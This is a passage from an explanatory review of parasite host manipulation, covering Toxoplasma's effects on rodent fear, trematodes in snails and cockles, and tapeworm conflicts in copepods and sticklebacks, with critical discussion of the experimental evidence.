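Worth and colleagues' most important objection is that nobody had shown that the altered behaviour increases transmission to cats. Zimmer reports that no one had run a large trapping study to see whether cats catch more infected prey. Tong and colleagues still described this as unknown eight years later.

Behaviour in a laboratory pen is a poor guide to how often predators eat infected animals. Beetles carrying the rat tapeworm *Hymenolepis diminuta* spend more time in the open, yet an experiment by Webster found that rats did not kill more of them. In killifish with trematodes, predation rose far more than the fish's behaviour suggested. The time a rat spends near cat urine therefore cannot show how much *Toxoplasma* raises its risk of being eaten by a cat, if at all.

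Webster considers it unethical to let cats hunt experimental rats. Eisen told Zimmer that this was "an almost impossible experiment to do right", because the result might differ in another setting. It would also need many rats. If cats caught 10 per cent of healthy rats and 15 per cent of infected ones during a trial (invented figures), researchers would have to release almost 700 of each kind to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

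Biologists could instead compare infection rates in rodents that cats have already killed with rates in rodents trapped at the same place. *Fatal Attraction Phenomenon in Humans*, a 2011 paper by Jaroslav Flegr and colleagues, notes that infected rats are easier to trap, which would bias this comparison too. The trapped sample would contain too many infected rats and hide part of any difference. The paper also mentions predation experiments on related parasites with similar life cycles, whose results agree with the finding about trapping. Those experiments make it more plausible that *Toxoplasma* raises predation, but they don't test it.

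Even a clear increase in predation would not show that the parasite targets the fear of cats. Webster cites a study of Californian sea otters in which otters with moderate or severe brain inflammation from *Toxoplasma* were 3.7 times as likely to be attacked by sharks as uninfected otters. The parasite cannot reproduce sexually in sharks, so the added risk is probably a by-product of disease.

Any effects on people would also be by-products, because cats rarely eat people. *Latent Toxoplasmosis Effects on Rodents and Humans* (Johnson and Koshy, 2020) reports a pooled analysis in which the odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis were 1.43 times as high in people with antibodies to the parasite, after adjustment for age and for journals' preference for positive results. Such studies can't establish whether the infection raises the risk of schizophrenia or the illness makes infection more likely.

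### A general loss of fear in mice

Boillat, Hammoudi and colleagues (2020), in *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii*, reached the opposite conclusion from Vyas and colleagues. They gave male mice a long series of tests, starting about a month after infection. Infected mice spent more time on the exposed arms of a raised maze and kept exploring an arena after healthy mice had lost interest. When an experimenter put a gloved hand in the cage, healthy mice tried to bury it or kept away, while infected mice went up and touched it.

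To test whether infected mice had lost their fear of cats in particular, the team built an arena with four connected chambers, one each for the mouse's own bedding, guinea pig urine, fox urine and bobcat urine. Uninfected mice stayed mostly near their own bedding. Infected mice left it more readily and spent longer investigating the guinea pig and fox urine, but were not particularly attracted to the bobcat urine. If infection mainly removed the fear of cats, their behavior should have changed most in the bobcat chamber.

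The arena was a weak test of fear, though. Uninfected mice investigated the three foreign smells for nearly equal times, so they were hardly more afraid of a fox or bobcat than of a guinea pig. In a second, more convincing experiment, the team placed an anaesthetised rat, a predator of mice, in the open part of a two-chamber box. Healthy mice stayed in the hideaway, while infected mice spent more time beside the rat. Infection had therefore reduced their fear of a predator other than a cat. The experiment included no live cat, so it could not show whether their fear of cats had fallen further.

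The team next asked whether proteins that the parasite exports into the host's cells cause the change. They infected mice with two mutant strains that cannot export most of these proteins, and the mice behaved like uninfected mice or were only partly affected. But both mutants also left far fewer cysts in the brain, so the researchers tested a third mutant that exports proteins normally but forms few cysts. Mice infected with it kept their fear. Mice infected with *Neospora caninum*, a close relative of *Toxoplasma* whose definitive hosts are dogs and their relatives, also did. These results fit the idea that the behaviour depends on how heavy the infection is, but Boillat and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the exported proteins from that of the number of cysts.

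Among all the infected mice, those with more cysts spent less time with their own smell and more time in the exposed parts of the maze. They also had higher levels of inflammatory immune signals. When the team mapped the cysts in five brains, the pattern differed from mouse to mouse. Most cysts were in the cortex, and they were not concentrated in the regions that control fear of predators. Vyas and colleagues had found about twice as many cysts per cubic millimetre in the rat amygdala as elsewhere, but the difference across the nine regions they examined became significant only after they grouped the regions.

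Boillat and colleagues attribute the loss of fear to inflammation, yet still call it an adaptive manipulation, because a fearless mouse is easier for cats to catch. A crude change can improve transmission even if it also helps other predators. *Toxoplasma* can infect those predators too, so few of them are complete dead ends. But this argument shows only that selection could favour a general loss of fear. Inflammation might cause the same behaviour even if the parasite gained nothing from it.

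The gut parasite *Eimeria vermiformis* makes mice less afraid of cats, although it seems to gain nothing from this. It never enters the brain, and it passes directly from mouse to mouse, so it loses its host if a cat eats the mouse. Some loss of fear may therefore be a general response of mice to infection, and only a loss beyond this would count as evidence that *Toxoplasma* manipulates its host.

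Tong and colleagues suggest that the experiments conflict largely because researchers used different animals and parasite strains. Mild strains in outbred rats tend to cause little sickness and narrow changes in behaviour, while virulent strains in inbred mice cause more sickness and broader changes. Some rat results are also unclear. In *Toxoplasma gondii induced cognitive impairment in rats via dysregulation of dopamine receptors* (2023), infected rats spent the most time near their own smell, followed by cat urine, dog urine and plain water, but the difference between cat and dog urine was smaller than the variation among rats for either one.

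### Fearless mice without detectable parasites

Inflammation that lasts as long as the cysts do cannot be the whole explanation. In *Mice Infected with Low-Virulence Strains of Toxoplasma gondii Lose Their Innate Aversion*, Ingram, Goodrich and colleagues (2013) tested a naturally mild strain and another that they expected mice to survive because it lacked a group of genes needed for its usual virulence. Each mouse spent an hour in a cage with a dish of bobcat or rabbit urine at one end, while infrared beams recorded its position. Uninfected mice avoided the bobcat urine. Both infected groups had lost this aversion three weeks after infection, and it had not returned after two or four months.

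When the team then examined the brains, mice with the milder natural strain still had parasites and inflammation. In mice given the weakened strain, the researchers found no parasite DNA and no more immune cells than in uninfected mice. They tested only a tenth of each brain, so they could have missed a few cysts. Earlier samples showed that the weakened strain had reached the brain region in some mice and that immune cells had briefly increased there. Ingram and colleagues conclude that the parasite may change the brain permanently during the first weeks, after which neither cysts nor continuing inflammation are needed to maintain the change.

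This result is compatible with Boillat and colleagues' finding that mice with more cysts behaved more abnormally. A heavier early infection could cause more lasting damage and also leave more cysts, so the two would be correlated even if the cysts did not cause the damage. Damage that outlasts the infection also looks more like a side effect than a precise adaptation, since a cat can't be infected by eating a parasite-free mouse. But the weakened strain was made in a laboratory, and natural strains usually persist, so there would have been little selection for an effect that stops when the parasite disappears.

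### The dopamine hypothesis

The best-known proposed mechanism is that the parasite changes the host's behaviour by raising levels of dopamine, a nerve-signalling chemical that affects motivation and movement. The American Society for Microbiology's *Toxoplasma Made Me Do It* (2026) still lists it among several possibilities. Mammals make dopamine in two steps. The enzyme tyrosine hydroxylase turns the amino acid tyrosine into L-DOPA, and a second enzyme turns L-DOPA into dopamine. In *A Unique Dual Activity Amino Acid Hydroxylase in Toxoplasma gondii*, Gaskell, Smith and colleagues (2009) reported that the parasite has two genes of its own for an enzyme that does the first step. *AAH1* is always active, while *AAH2* becomes more active as the parasite forms cysts.

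Experiments before and after this discovery supported the idea. Haloperidol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, had already prevented the change in infected rats, and a later study found that infected dopamine-producing cells released several times as much dopamine as uninfected ones. But haloperidol also acts against the parasite in cell cultures, so it might have worked by limiting the infection. Other researchers found no rise in dopamine. Johnson and Koshy had rejected the hypothesis by 2020, because three studies had found the same changes in mice whether or not *AAH2* had been deleted from the parasite.

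Calvo-Urbano, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *The role of parasite-produced dopamine in Toxoplasma gondii-altered host behaviour*, revived it in December 2025 with an experiment on 85 rats. Webster was among the researchers. Instead of deleting a gene, they engineered parasites to make extra enzyme and compared five groups:

| Group | Rats | Parasite's enzyme production |
|---|---|---|
| Uninfected | 24 | – |
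| Wild type | 23 | Normal |
| Engineered control | 12 | Normal, but with other genetic changes |
| Middle line | 11 | Raised |
| High line | 15 | Raised further |

Six weeks after infection, each rat spent two and a half hours in a pen with the four smells of the original experiment, while a camera tracked it automatically. The share of time spent near the cat urine was smallest in uninfected rats and increased in rats infected with the engineered control, the middle line, the high line and the wild type, in that order. Uninfected rats also moved faster near the cat urine than elsewhere, but rats infected with the high line or the wild type did not.

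The researchers give three reasons for using rats and long tests. Mice often fall ill or die from the infection, and some run in circles, so general sickness may hide subtler effects. None of the rats became visibly ill, and human infections are thought to resemble rat infections more closely than mouse infections. Many mouse tests lasted only five or ten minutes, while earlier work suggested that detecting the change reliably takes two and a half hours. Finally, some mouse experiments used only females, or tests that did not involve the smell of cats.

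Tong and colleagues describe research that traced the change in male rats to testosterone because castration prevented it. Calvo-Urbano and colleagues found that sex made no difference to the share of time spent near cat urine, so testosterone from the testes cannot explain the effect in females.

The link between the enzyme and the behaviour is suggestive but not strong. The researchers could clearly distinguish the high line from the other two engineered lines, but not the engineered control from the uninfected rats. They left out one rat infected with the engineered control that had spent over 95 per cent of its time near the cat urine. Including it raised that group's average substantially, which weakens the trend.

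A bigger problem is that the wild type, which makes a normal amount of the enzyme, had a stronger effect than either line that makes extra. Calvo-Urbano and colleagues suggest that genetic engineering weakens the parasite. If so, it may have weakened the three engineered lines to different degrees, and the high line may simply have infected rats more successfully. The researchers found cysts in every infected rat's brain, but their statistical models did not account for the number of cysts. They also measured dopamine in cultured cells, not in the rats' brains.

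### What the enzyme genes were selected for

Even if the enzymes change a rat's behaviour, selection may have favoured their genes for a different reason. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2017), in *The aromatic amino acid hydroxylase genes AAH1 and AAH2 in Toxoplasma gondii*, deleted each gene separately and then both. They infected mice with the altered parasites, fed the mice's brains to kittens, and counted the oocysts in the kittens' faeces. Parasites without *AAH2* did slightly worse than normal parasites. Those without *AAH1*, or without both genes, infected the gut poorly and produced far fewer oocysts.

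The researchers suspect that the parasite needs the enzymes to build the oocyst's wall. A related parasite makes L-DOPA as an intermediate when it forms the chemical links that strengthen the wall, and surveys of *Toxoplasma* proteins have found both enzymes in oocysts but not in the stages that live in rodents. *Neospora*, which forms its oocysts in dogs, has a similar gene, as we would expect if the gene helps make oocysts rather than altering the behaviour of a cat's prey.

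A parasite that makes more oocysts leaves more descendants, however its rodent host behaves. Selection for oocyst production alone could have kept both genes, and any effect of the enzymes on the rodent's behaviour might be a side effect of that selection. The best evidence for a separate role in the rodent is that *AAH2* becomes more active as cysts form. But cats swallow these cysts, so the parasite may be making the enzyme in preparation for its next stage, inside the cat.

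Critics of the deletion studies in mice, including Calvo-Urbano and colleagues, object that removing *AAH2* leaves *AAH1* to make L-DOPA. Johnson and Koshy describe *AAH1* as essential, but Wang and colleagues found that a parasite lacking both genes grew normally in cultured cells. Researchers could now test the enzymes' role directly by infecting rats with this parasite and repeating the long test with cat urine. If the rats lost their fear, the enzymes would not be necessary for the effect. If the rats stayed afraid, the enzymes would be part of the mechanism, but the genes' role in oocyst production would still be enough to explain why the parasite has them. To find out whether selection also favoured the effect on behaviour, researchers would need to switch off *AAH2* only in the cysts, leave oocyst production intact, and see whether fewer of the parasites reached a cat.

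## Trematodes in snails and other molluscs

Trematodes make it easier than *Toxoplasma* does to tell manipulation from illness, because several species often infect the same kind of snail and need different things from it. Some can mature only if a bird eats the snail. Others release larvae into the water for months, so they reproduce less if a bird eats the snail early. If the snail's odd behaviour is just a side effect of infection, both kinds of parasite should have much the same effect, but if selection on the parasites produced it, only those that need a bird to eat the snail should expose it to birds.

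### Why the first host is nearly always a snail

Most trematodes begin life much as the lancet fluke does, although in some species the larva burrows into the snail instead of being eaten as an egg. The parasite multiplies asexually in the snail, producing larvae called cercariae. In most species the cercariae leave the snail, swim off and form cysts in a second animal, on a plant or on a hard surface. They become adults once the definitive host swallows the cysts.

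Nearly 90 per cent of the 25,000 described trematode species have a snail as their first host, according to *Digenean larvae* (Żbikowska and Żbikowski, 2015), and almost all the others have another mollusc. Trematodes probably inherited this dependence on molluscs. *Parasitic Behaviors of the Lancet Liver Fluke* (Kuziel, 2010), a student paper, outlines the hypothesis that their ancestor lived only in molluscs. Under this hypothesis, some of its descendants survived when a predator ate the mollusc, and the predator became an extra host. The nearest relatives of these trematodes, a small group called aspidogastreans, also live mostly in molluscs, which is consistent with the hypothesis, but biologists still dispute the order in which trematodes gained their hosts.

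Because the parasite multiplies in the snail, it often takes over the snail's reproductive organs and sterilises it. Like crabs castrated by *Sacculina*, these snails can't pass on any defence they show afterwards, so a host response is a less likely explanation than in most animals. An infected snail may still react in a way that evolved to deal with something else, such as hunger.

### The pulsating sacs of Leucochloridium

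*Leucochloridium* lives in land snails and matures in songbirds. When its larvae are ready to infect a bird, the parasite pushes long sacs full of them into the snail's tentacles. The sacs have white, green and black stripes and pulsate 60 to 80 times a minute, so a tentacle looks rather like a crawling caterpillar.

The colours and the pulsing belong to the parasite's own body, and a sac that bursts out of the tentacle keeps pulsating. Selection can shape this display as it shapes the colours of any animal, without an extended phenotype. Manipulation of behaviour would require the snail itself to act differently, for example by climbing into the light. In 1874 Ernst Zeller showed that captive birds tear out the sacs and swallow them, sometimes after beating them against a perch as they would a caterpillar. His experiments support the idea that the display attracts birds, but they are not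 evidence about the snail's behaviour.

The evidence about behaviour in this famous case consisted only of remarks from 1922 and 1931 that infected snails seek bright, exposed places. Wesołowska and Wesołowski (2014), in *Do Leucochloridium sporocysts manipulate the behaviour of their snail hosts?*, tested this in a wet forest in Poland. They found 30 snails with pulsating sacs, matched each with three neighbours of similar size that showed no sign of infection, and watched each group of four for 45 minutes.

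The infected snails sat about a third higher in the plants than the controls, and in brighter light. Sixteen of the 30 were fully exposed at every check, compared with 25 of the 90 controls. They also moved more. Only 27 per cent stayed in one place throughout, compared with 61 per cent of the controls. Movement was the most strongly altered trait, with a difference between the medians of 3.2 times the spread of the middle half of the controls, compared with 1.5 times for height.

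The search method may have exaggerated the differences in height and light. Pulsating sacs are easiest to see on high, well-lit leaves, so the biologists could have missed infected snails in the shade, whereas they looked for controls right down to the ground. This objection applies less to the difference in movement, but that difference contradicts the 1931 account, which described snails infected with a related *Leucochloridium* as extremely sluggish. A sluggish snail that stayed in the open would have suited the parasite too, so the theory doesn't clearly predict whether infected snails should move more or less.

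The snails had also caught the parasite naturally, so the behaviour might have come before the infection. A snail that climbs and roams a lot may come across more bird droppings and swallow more eggs. Some of the controls may have carried young infections that had not yet produced sacs. Biologists could deal with both problems by infecting snails in the laboratory and recording their behaviour before infection, after infection but before the sacs appear, and after the sacs appear.

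Wesołowska and Wesołowski did not measure predation. They knew of no study that documented wild songbirds attacking snails with sacs, a gap they called "quite embarrassing". National Geographic's *New Study Upholds Reputation of Classic Parasite* describes a television series in which a flycatcher eats an infected snail, but one filmed attack can't show how often birds do this, or whether the snail's position matters. Researchers could fix infected snails to high and low leaves and count the missing sacs rather than the dead snails, because a bird can tear out the sac and leave the snail.

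### Microphallus and the hours of the day

The trematode *Atriophallophorus winterbourni*, which biologists long called *Microphallus*, lives inside the New Zealand mud snail, *Potamopyrgus antipodarum*, where birds can't see it. The snail swallows the parasite's eggs from the sediment, and the larvae replace much of the snail's reproductive tissue and digestive gland. *Immune response to sympatric and allopatric parasites in a snail-trematode interaction* reports that infective cysts are common about 90 days after infection at 16°C. The cysts never leave the snail, so a duck or other water bird has to eat the snail to become infected.

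Edward Levri and Curtis Lively reported in 1996 that snails carrying infective cysts stayed on top of rocks in the early morning, when ducks feed most, and were underneath later in the day. *The Complex Interplay of Parasites, Their Hosts, and Circadian Clocks* points out that hunger could explain why they stayed on top longer, since a snail that loses food to a parasite may need to graze for longer.

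The retreat under the rocks is harder to explain, because ducks also feed during the day, though at a lower rate. To explain it, Levri (1998), in *The influence of non-host predators on parasite-induced behavioral changes*, examined the gut contents of a local fish in which the parasite can't mature. The fish ate snails mainly from late morning to early afternoon, when infected snails go under the rocks. Snails from the fish's guts were also infected less often than snails in the lake as a whole.

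A parasite could benefit if its snail hides from fish, even if the snail then meets fewer ducks. Suppose that an exposed snail has a 2 per cent chance of being eaten by a duck in the early morning, and that for the rest of the day the risks are 1 per cent from ducks and 6 per cent from fish. Another 1 per cent of snails die each day from other causes (all figures invented). If the snail stays out all day, its parasites have a chance of 3/(3 + 6 + 1), or 30 per cent, of reaching a duck. If it hides after the early morning, the chance is 2/(2 + 1), or 67 per cent. In general, extra hours of exposure help the parasite only if ducks' share of the predation in those hours is higher than the parasite's chance of reaching a duck if the snail hides during them. In this example, ducks' share is one in seven, far below 67 per cent.

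The evidence from the fish is weaker than it looks, because infection is much more common at the lake's edge than in deeper water. If the fish feed further out, they will swallow few infected snails at any time of day. The daily timing itself is better supported. In *Parasite-induced alteration of diurnal rhythms in a freshwater snail*, Levri, Lunnen and colleagues (2007) tested how snails responded to light and to the vertical before and after nine in the morning. Snails with *Microphallus* differed from uninfected ones early in the morning but behaved much like them later. Snails with other parasites behaved like uninfected ones at both times. To explain this result, general illness would have to come and go with the time of day and occur only with *Microphallus*.

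### Hunger, sterility and the stage of the parasite

Levri (1999), in *Parasite-induced change in host behavior of a freshwater snail*, tested two explanations that don't involve manipulation. One was that sterility alone changes a snail's behaviour, in which case other parasites that sterilise snails should have the same effect. In the field, however, snails with *Microphallus* were on top of rocks by day less often than snails with two other groups of sterilising parasites. This shows that the effect is specific to *Microphallus*, but the difference is in hiding rather than exposure. It therefore supports manipulation only when combined with the daily pattern, in which infected snails are exposed early and hide later.

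To test whether hunger keeps infected snails on top of rocks, Levri removed the food there. Uninfected snails moved underneath, but snails infected with *Microphallus* stayed on top. Hunger doesn't easily explain this, although a very hungry snail might search longer before giving up.

The same lake also provides evidence of a larger movement. Feijen, Buser and colleagues (2023), in *Parasite infection and the movement of the aquatic snail Potamopyrgus antipodarum*, laid ten five-metre mesh tubes down the slope of the lake bed, from a depth of 0.8 metres to 2.8 metres. They released about 800 snails at the deep end of each tube, and after 11 days divers sealed the tubes into sections. One tube was faulty. In the other nine, 35 per cent of the snails in the shallowest section carried *A. winterbourni*, compared with 11 per cent of the snails at the start. In the middle and deepest sections,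 about 5 per cent did.

*Notocotylus*, another trematode in the same snails, was equally common at all depths. Its cercariae leave the snail and form cysts on plants and shells, so it benefits much less if a duck eats the snail. Selection on the parasites should produce this difference between the two species. The difference also counts against hunger as the explanation, because snails with *Notocotylus* are more vulnerable to starvation than snails with *A. winterbourni* and should have moved more if they were looking for food. Speed doesn't explain why infected snails reached the shallows first either, since infection slows them down.

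All the snails came from the lake's edge and had caught their parasites naturally. If infection is more likely in shallow water, snails that prefer the shallows will be infected more often, even without manipulation. Feijen and colleagues answer that such snails should prefer the shallows before the parasite matures, yet all four snails with immature infections were in the deepest sections. If immature infections had been equally common in every section, the chance of this would have been only about 2 per cent. But four snails is a small sample, and every snail started at the deep end, so slow or ill snails would have stayed there too.

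The shallow ends of the tubes were still too deep for dabbling ducks, which normally feed in no more than half a metre of water. The experiment therefore shows that infected snails move toward shallower water, but not that ducks eat more of them.

### Cockles that cannot dig

*Curtuteria australis* changes its host simply by damaging it. It multiplies in a whelk, and its cercariae then enter a New Zealand cockle with the water the cockle draws in. They form cysts in the foot, the muscle the cockle digs with. Cockles normally live buried in sand or mud, but a foot full of cysts no longer anchors or contracts properly, so a heavily infected cockle that comes to the surface can't bury itself again. Oystercatchers, the definitive hosts, can then pick it up easily.

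In *Manipulation of a mollusc by a trophically transmitted parasite* (1998), Thomas and Poulin moved cockles to a new patch of shore. Those from the surface failed to bury themselves, while those that had been buried stayed buried. In a predation test on the shore, birds took far more surfaced cockles than buried ones. In *Genetics, intensity-dependence, and host manipulation in the trematode Curtuteria australis* (2010), Leung, Keeney and Poulin put the increase at sevenfold.

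Hundreds of cysts can stop a muscle working without any special chemical, but selection could still have shaped where the larvae settle. Leung and colleagues argue that it has, because the cysts occur only in the foot, although the larvae could settle in other tissues. The larvae are unlikely to settle there for a richer food supply. *Himasthla spp. (Trematoda) in the edible cockle Cerastoderma edule*, a review of related trematodes in European cockles, describes the encysted stage as energetically inert, so it should gain little from better-fed tissue. A more serious alternative is that the larvae settle where the water carries them. Leung and colleagues note that currents inside the cockle may make the tip of the foot the easiest place to reach.

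The tip is also where cysts damage the foot. Cysts there are at risk because fish called spotties, in which the parasite can't mature, bite the tips off the feet of cockles struggling to dig. Mouritsen and Poulin (2003), in *Parasite-induced trophic facilitation exploited by a non-host predator*, found fresh bites on 83 per cent of surfaced cockles and 14 per cent of buried ones. Cysts at the base of the foot escape the fish and still benefit if a bird eats the cockle. If the larvae could settle anywhere in the foot equally easily, we would expect selection to favour settling at the base, unless damaging the tip helped them enough to outweigh the losses to fish.

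Leung and colleagues tested whether larvae differ genetically in their tendency to settle in the tip of the cockle's foot. They exposed 53 cockles to dyed larvae from ten clones and later found 56 per cent of the new cysts in the tip, with no significant difference between clones. They therefore found no sign of inherited variation on which selection could act now, though it may have existed in the past. New larvae were more likely to settle in the tip if many cysts were already there. This could benefit the larvae, because a few cysts don't stop a cockle digging, and a larva that joins a small group takes the risk of settling in the tip without gaining anything. But the same pattern would appear if the tip were easier to reach in some cockles than in others.

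Whether the damage benefits the parasite depends on how many parasites the fish eat. Mouritsen and Poulin estimate that, of the parasites in surfaced cockles, 2.5 per cent reach a bird, 17.1 per cent end up in fish and 3.7 per cent in whelks. The rest go back underground, because the cockle's foot regrows in about 18 days on average and it can dig again. About 11 per cent of the parasites that leave a surfaced cockle therefore reach a bird. Surfacing improves a parasite's chance of ever reaching a bird only if that chance is below about 11 per cent in a buried cockle, and nobody has measured it. Mouritsen and Poulin think the strategy works where oystercatchers eat mostly other prey and take surfaced cockles as well because they are easy to get. Where the birds live almost entirely on cockles, they expect selection against it.

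Simple damage can be an adaptation if larvae evolved to settle in the foot because damage there makes birds more likely to eat the host. In cockles, the larvae do settle in a particular place, and birds do eat more of the damaged cockles. But it remains uncertain whether the larvae gained by birds outnumber those lost to fish, and whether currents alone could explain where the larvae settle. Related *Himasthla* species also encyst in cockles' feet, and one of them slows digging. These parasites may all have inherited the habit from a common ancestor, so they are not clearly independent cases.

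### Parasites that need the snail alive

Parasites that release their larvae into the water benefit from a snail that lives longer or sits in the right place. Dimming light makes the larvae (cercariae) of *Plagiorchis elegans* emerge from pond snails. Lowenberger and Rau (1994) found that infected snails rose to the top of the water within 15 minutes of the light dimming and stayed there for two or three hours. This may spread the larvae better, but the snails could also rise because the emerging larvae disturb them.

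Żbikowska and Żbikowski let great pond snails choose their temperature. Uninfected snails settled at an average of 25.0°C, but snails shedding the larvae of a *Notocotylus* species chose 17.6°C. In separate tests, infected snails lived for 52 days at 18°C and 19 days at 26°C, and they released more larvae at the lower temperature. The snail and the parasite both live longer in the cold, so survival alone can't show whether the preference is an adaptation of the snail or of the parasite. Infected snails are sterile, so it is hard to see what they gain from the extra weeks, but the preference could be a general defence that evolved against other infections.

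*Parorchis acanthus* seems to do little more than make its host eat less. It infects the marsh periwinkle, a snail that grazes on cordgrass in the salt marshes of the southern United States. Morton (2018), in *Infection by Parorchis acanthus (Trematoda) decreases grazing by the keystone gastropod*, gave 60 infected and 60 uninfected snails fresh cordgrass for three days, and the infected ones ate over 80 per cent less. Morton then infected healthy snails in the laboratory. Before infection they grazed as much as the controls, and 16 weeks later they grazed much less, so the infection caused the change.

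Illness alone can explain the reduced grazing. The parasite's larvae spread through the snail's body and may damage the digestive gland, and a sterilised snail may also need less food. Morton did not test either mechanism. Birds become infected with *Parorchis* by eating the cysts that its cercariae form on crab shells and other hard surfaces, so a sluggish snail does not obviously help the parasite reach a bird.

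In another snail, the marsh periwinkle, *Parorchis* reduces climbing. This could help the parasite, which releases its cercariae when the snail is under water, because a snail near the ground spends more time submerged. But periwinkles climb to escape predators that arrive with the tide, and a predator that eats the snail ends the supply of larvae. To tell whether the behaviour helps the parasite, biologists would have to compare how many larvae infected climbers and non-climbers release over their lives on a real marsh.

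## Experiments and pooled data that separate manipulation from side effects

Most experiments on host manipulation compare infected animals with uninfected ones. They can show that infection changes behaviour, but the same change could often be a selected manipulation, a host response or a side effect. For example, Martini, Cioli and colleagues (2024), in *Echinococcus multilocularis infection affects risk-taking behaviour in Microtus arvalis*, filmed nine infected and five uninfected voles for a day each. The infected voles ate 151 times on average, compared with 89 for the others, and spent about 23 hours above their bedding instead of 17. In the wild, this would expose them to foxes, in which the tapeworm matures. But the larvae form growths in the vole's liver, and the vole may eat more simply because it is feeding them. Four tests, of exploration, hiding, running and reaction to a puff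 of air, showed no difference between the groups.

Better experiments vary something for which the explanations predict different results, such as the age of a second parasite in the same host or how hungry the host is.

### Two tapeworms in one fish

The tapeworm *Schistocephalus solidus*, which changes the behaviour of copepods, passes from them to a fish, the three-spined stickleback, and reproduces in a bird that eats the fish. Biologists usually assume that the worm can infect a bird once it weighs 50 milligrams. If a bird eats the fish much earlier, the worm dies.

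A fish that carries an old and a young worm therefore provides a test. If the worms manipulate the fish, the old one should make it bold and the young one should keep it cautious, so the fish should behave somewhere in between or as it would with the old worm alone. If the worms only take energy, the fish with both should be the boldest, because two worms take more than one and a hungrier fish accepts more risk to feed.

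Hafer and Milinski (2015), in *An experimental conflict of interest between parasites*, ran this test on 113 laboratory-bred sticklebacks. They fed each fish an infected copepod on day 0, on day 31, on both days or on neither, then tested it four times, ten days apart. In each test, they let the fish eat two bloodworms, dipped a model heron's head into the tank, and recorded how soon the fish fed again and how much it ate in the next five minutes.

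In all four tests, fish with both worms resumed feeding sooner and ate more than uninfected fish. Compared with fish that had only the old worm, they ate more in the first two tests and resumed feeding sooner in the fourth. The young worm therefore seems to have added to the old worm's effect, as the energy explanation predicts.

The evidence is thinner for the second and third tests, which matter most because the conflict between the worms was clearest then. The old worms typically became infective around the second or third test, while young worms living alone in a fish did so around the fourth. In the second and third tests, only one of the four comparisons between fish with both worms and fish with the old worm alone was significant after correction for multiple testing.

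By the second test, the fish that carried only a young worm already resumed feeding sooner than uninfected fish, although their worms were about a month old and probably weighed less than 25 milligrams. Nobody has found a worm that small establishing itself in a bird, so selection for reaching birds can't explain why these fish were bolder. However, Hafer and Milinski cite an earlier experiment in which sticklebacks changed their response to a model bird only after their worms had reached about 50 milligrams, as expected if the worms were manipulating them.

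### Hungry fish and full fish

Even if a young worm only drains energy, an old worm could still be manipulating the fish. Hafer and Milinski tested this by varying hunger. Energy loss should make no difference to a fish that has eaten all it can, but an infective worm would benefit if its host took risks even when full. They tested 188 older sticklebacks, some infected and some not, six or ten weeks after infection. Before the test they either starved the fish for three days or fed them until they were full.

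Fish with worms were no bolder than fish without them when full, as the energy explanation predicts, but they were no bolder when starved either. The experiment therefore could not show, as intended, that food removes the effect of infection. It was also small, with only six full and eleven starved infected fish in the later analysis of hiding.

Hafer and Milinski chose larger fish because a big worm can squeeze a small fish's gut so much that the fish never feels full. Larger fish probably lose proportionally less energy to a worm, which could explain why infection had no effect. They argue that true manipulation should work in large fish too, but it may not if the effect depends on how much of some substance a worm secretes relative to the size of the fish. Two earlier studies they cite support the energy explanation better, because in them naturally infected sticklebacks were bolder than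 uninfected ones when hungry but equally cautious when full.

Even a clear result of this kind would rule out only manipulation that works independently of hunger. A worm that evolved to make its host hungrier, because hungry fish are easier to catch, might also have less effect on a full fish.

Svensson, Eghbal and colleagues (2022) report in *How cunning is the puppet-master?* that infected sticklebacks also seem to be fearless in general. We would expect this from a hungry fish, but it doesn't rule out manipulation, because crude manipulation can still improve the parasite's transmission.

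### The same worm in copepods

In *When parasites disagree*, Hafer and Milinski (2015) set up the same conflict in copepods, the worm's first host, by infecting them on day 0, day 7 or both. Every other day they dropped the copepods' plate three millimetres to imitate a predator's failed attack. A copepod that stays still afterwards is harder to find, so they filmed the copepods for 15 minutes and measured how often each one moved during a minute just after the drop and during the last minute.

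A single young worm made its copepod less active than uninfected copepods. Once the worm became infective, the copepod's activity rose, but only to the normal level. Two infective worms of the same age raised activity more than one did.

If each worm kept its own effect, a copepod with one old and one young worm should have shown intermediate activity. Instead, it behaved like a copepod with only the old worm. The young worm might have been too small to matter, so Hafer and Milinski repeated the experiment with two young worms, which together have about the volume of one old worm. Two young worms made no detectable difference either. The old, infective worm seems to cancel the effect of the younger ones, which biologists call sabotage. The copepod's activity rose further when the young worm became infective too.

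Sickness explains these results poorly, because it would have to slow a copepod while the worm is small and stop doing so when the worm is larger. Two young worms should also make a copepod sicker than one, yet two did not reduce its activity more than one did. Energy loss could explain why activity rises later, but not why it falls first.

A host response is harder to exclude. Copepods may keep still as a reaction to a new infection, and an earlier infection may dull their reaction to a later one. The older worm always arrived first, so the experiment can't distinguish this from sabotage. Biologists could test this by killing the first worm before introducing the second. If a dead worm still cancelled the young worm's effect, the copepod's own reaction would be the likelier explanation. Perrot-Minnot, Cézilly and Musset used a similar method on amphipods in *Laser-based selective killing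 of a manipulative parasite*. They killed thorny-headed worms inside the living hosts with a laser, which partly reversed the changes in the hosts.

A parasite can also sabotage manipulation by another species. Hafer and Milinski (2016), in *Inter- and intraspecific conflicts between parasites over host manipulation*, added a roundworm, *Camallanus lacustris*, that also travels from copepods to fish. An infective roundworm completely cancelled the effect of a younger worm of either species, while an infective tapeworm only partly reduced the effect of a young roundworm.

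Sabotage may be a by-product. Few copepods carry even one tapeworm, so selection for interfering with a second worm is probably weak. Hafer and Milinski suggest that an infective tapeworm may cancel the young worm's effect by the same mechanism it uses to end its own earlier effect on the copepod. Selection for ending its own effect would then be enough to explain the sabotage.

If these interpretations are right, the same parasite manipulates one host and only takes energy from another. Hafer and Milinski think selection could add little to the stickleback's risk-taking, because an infective worm is so large that its demand for energy already makes the fish take risks. Young worms would benefit from a more cautious fish, but they don't make it more cautious, which remains puzzling. One possible reason is that the fish has to grow large before the worm can, and a fish that hides all day grows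 slowly.

### Breeding worms for stronger or weaker effects

Biologists can also study manipulation by selectively breeding parasites. In *Experimental evolution of parasitic host manipulation*, Hafer‐Hahmann (2019) selected tapeworms for or against manipulation of their copepod hosts over three generations.

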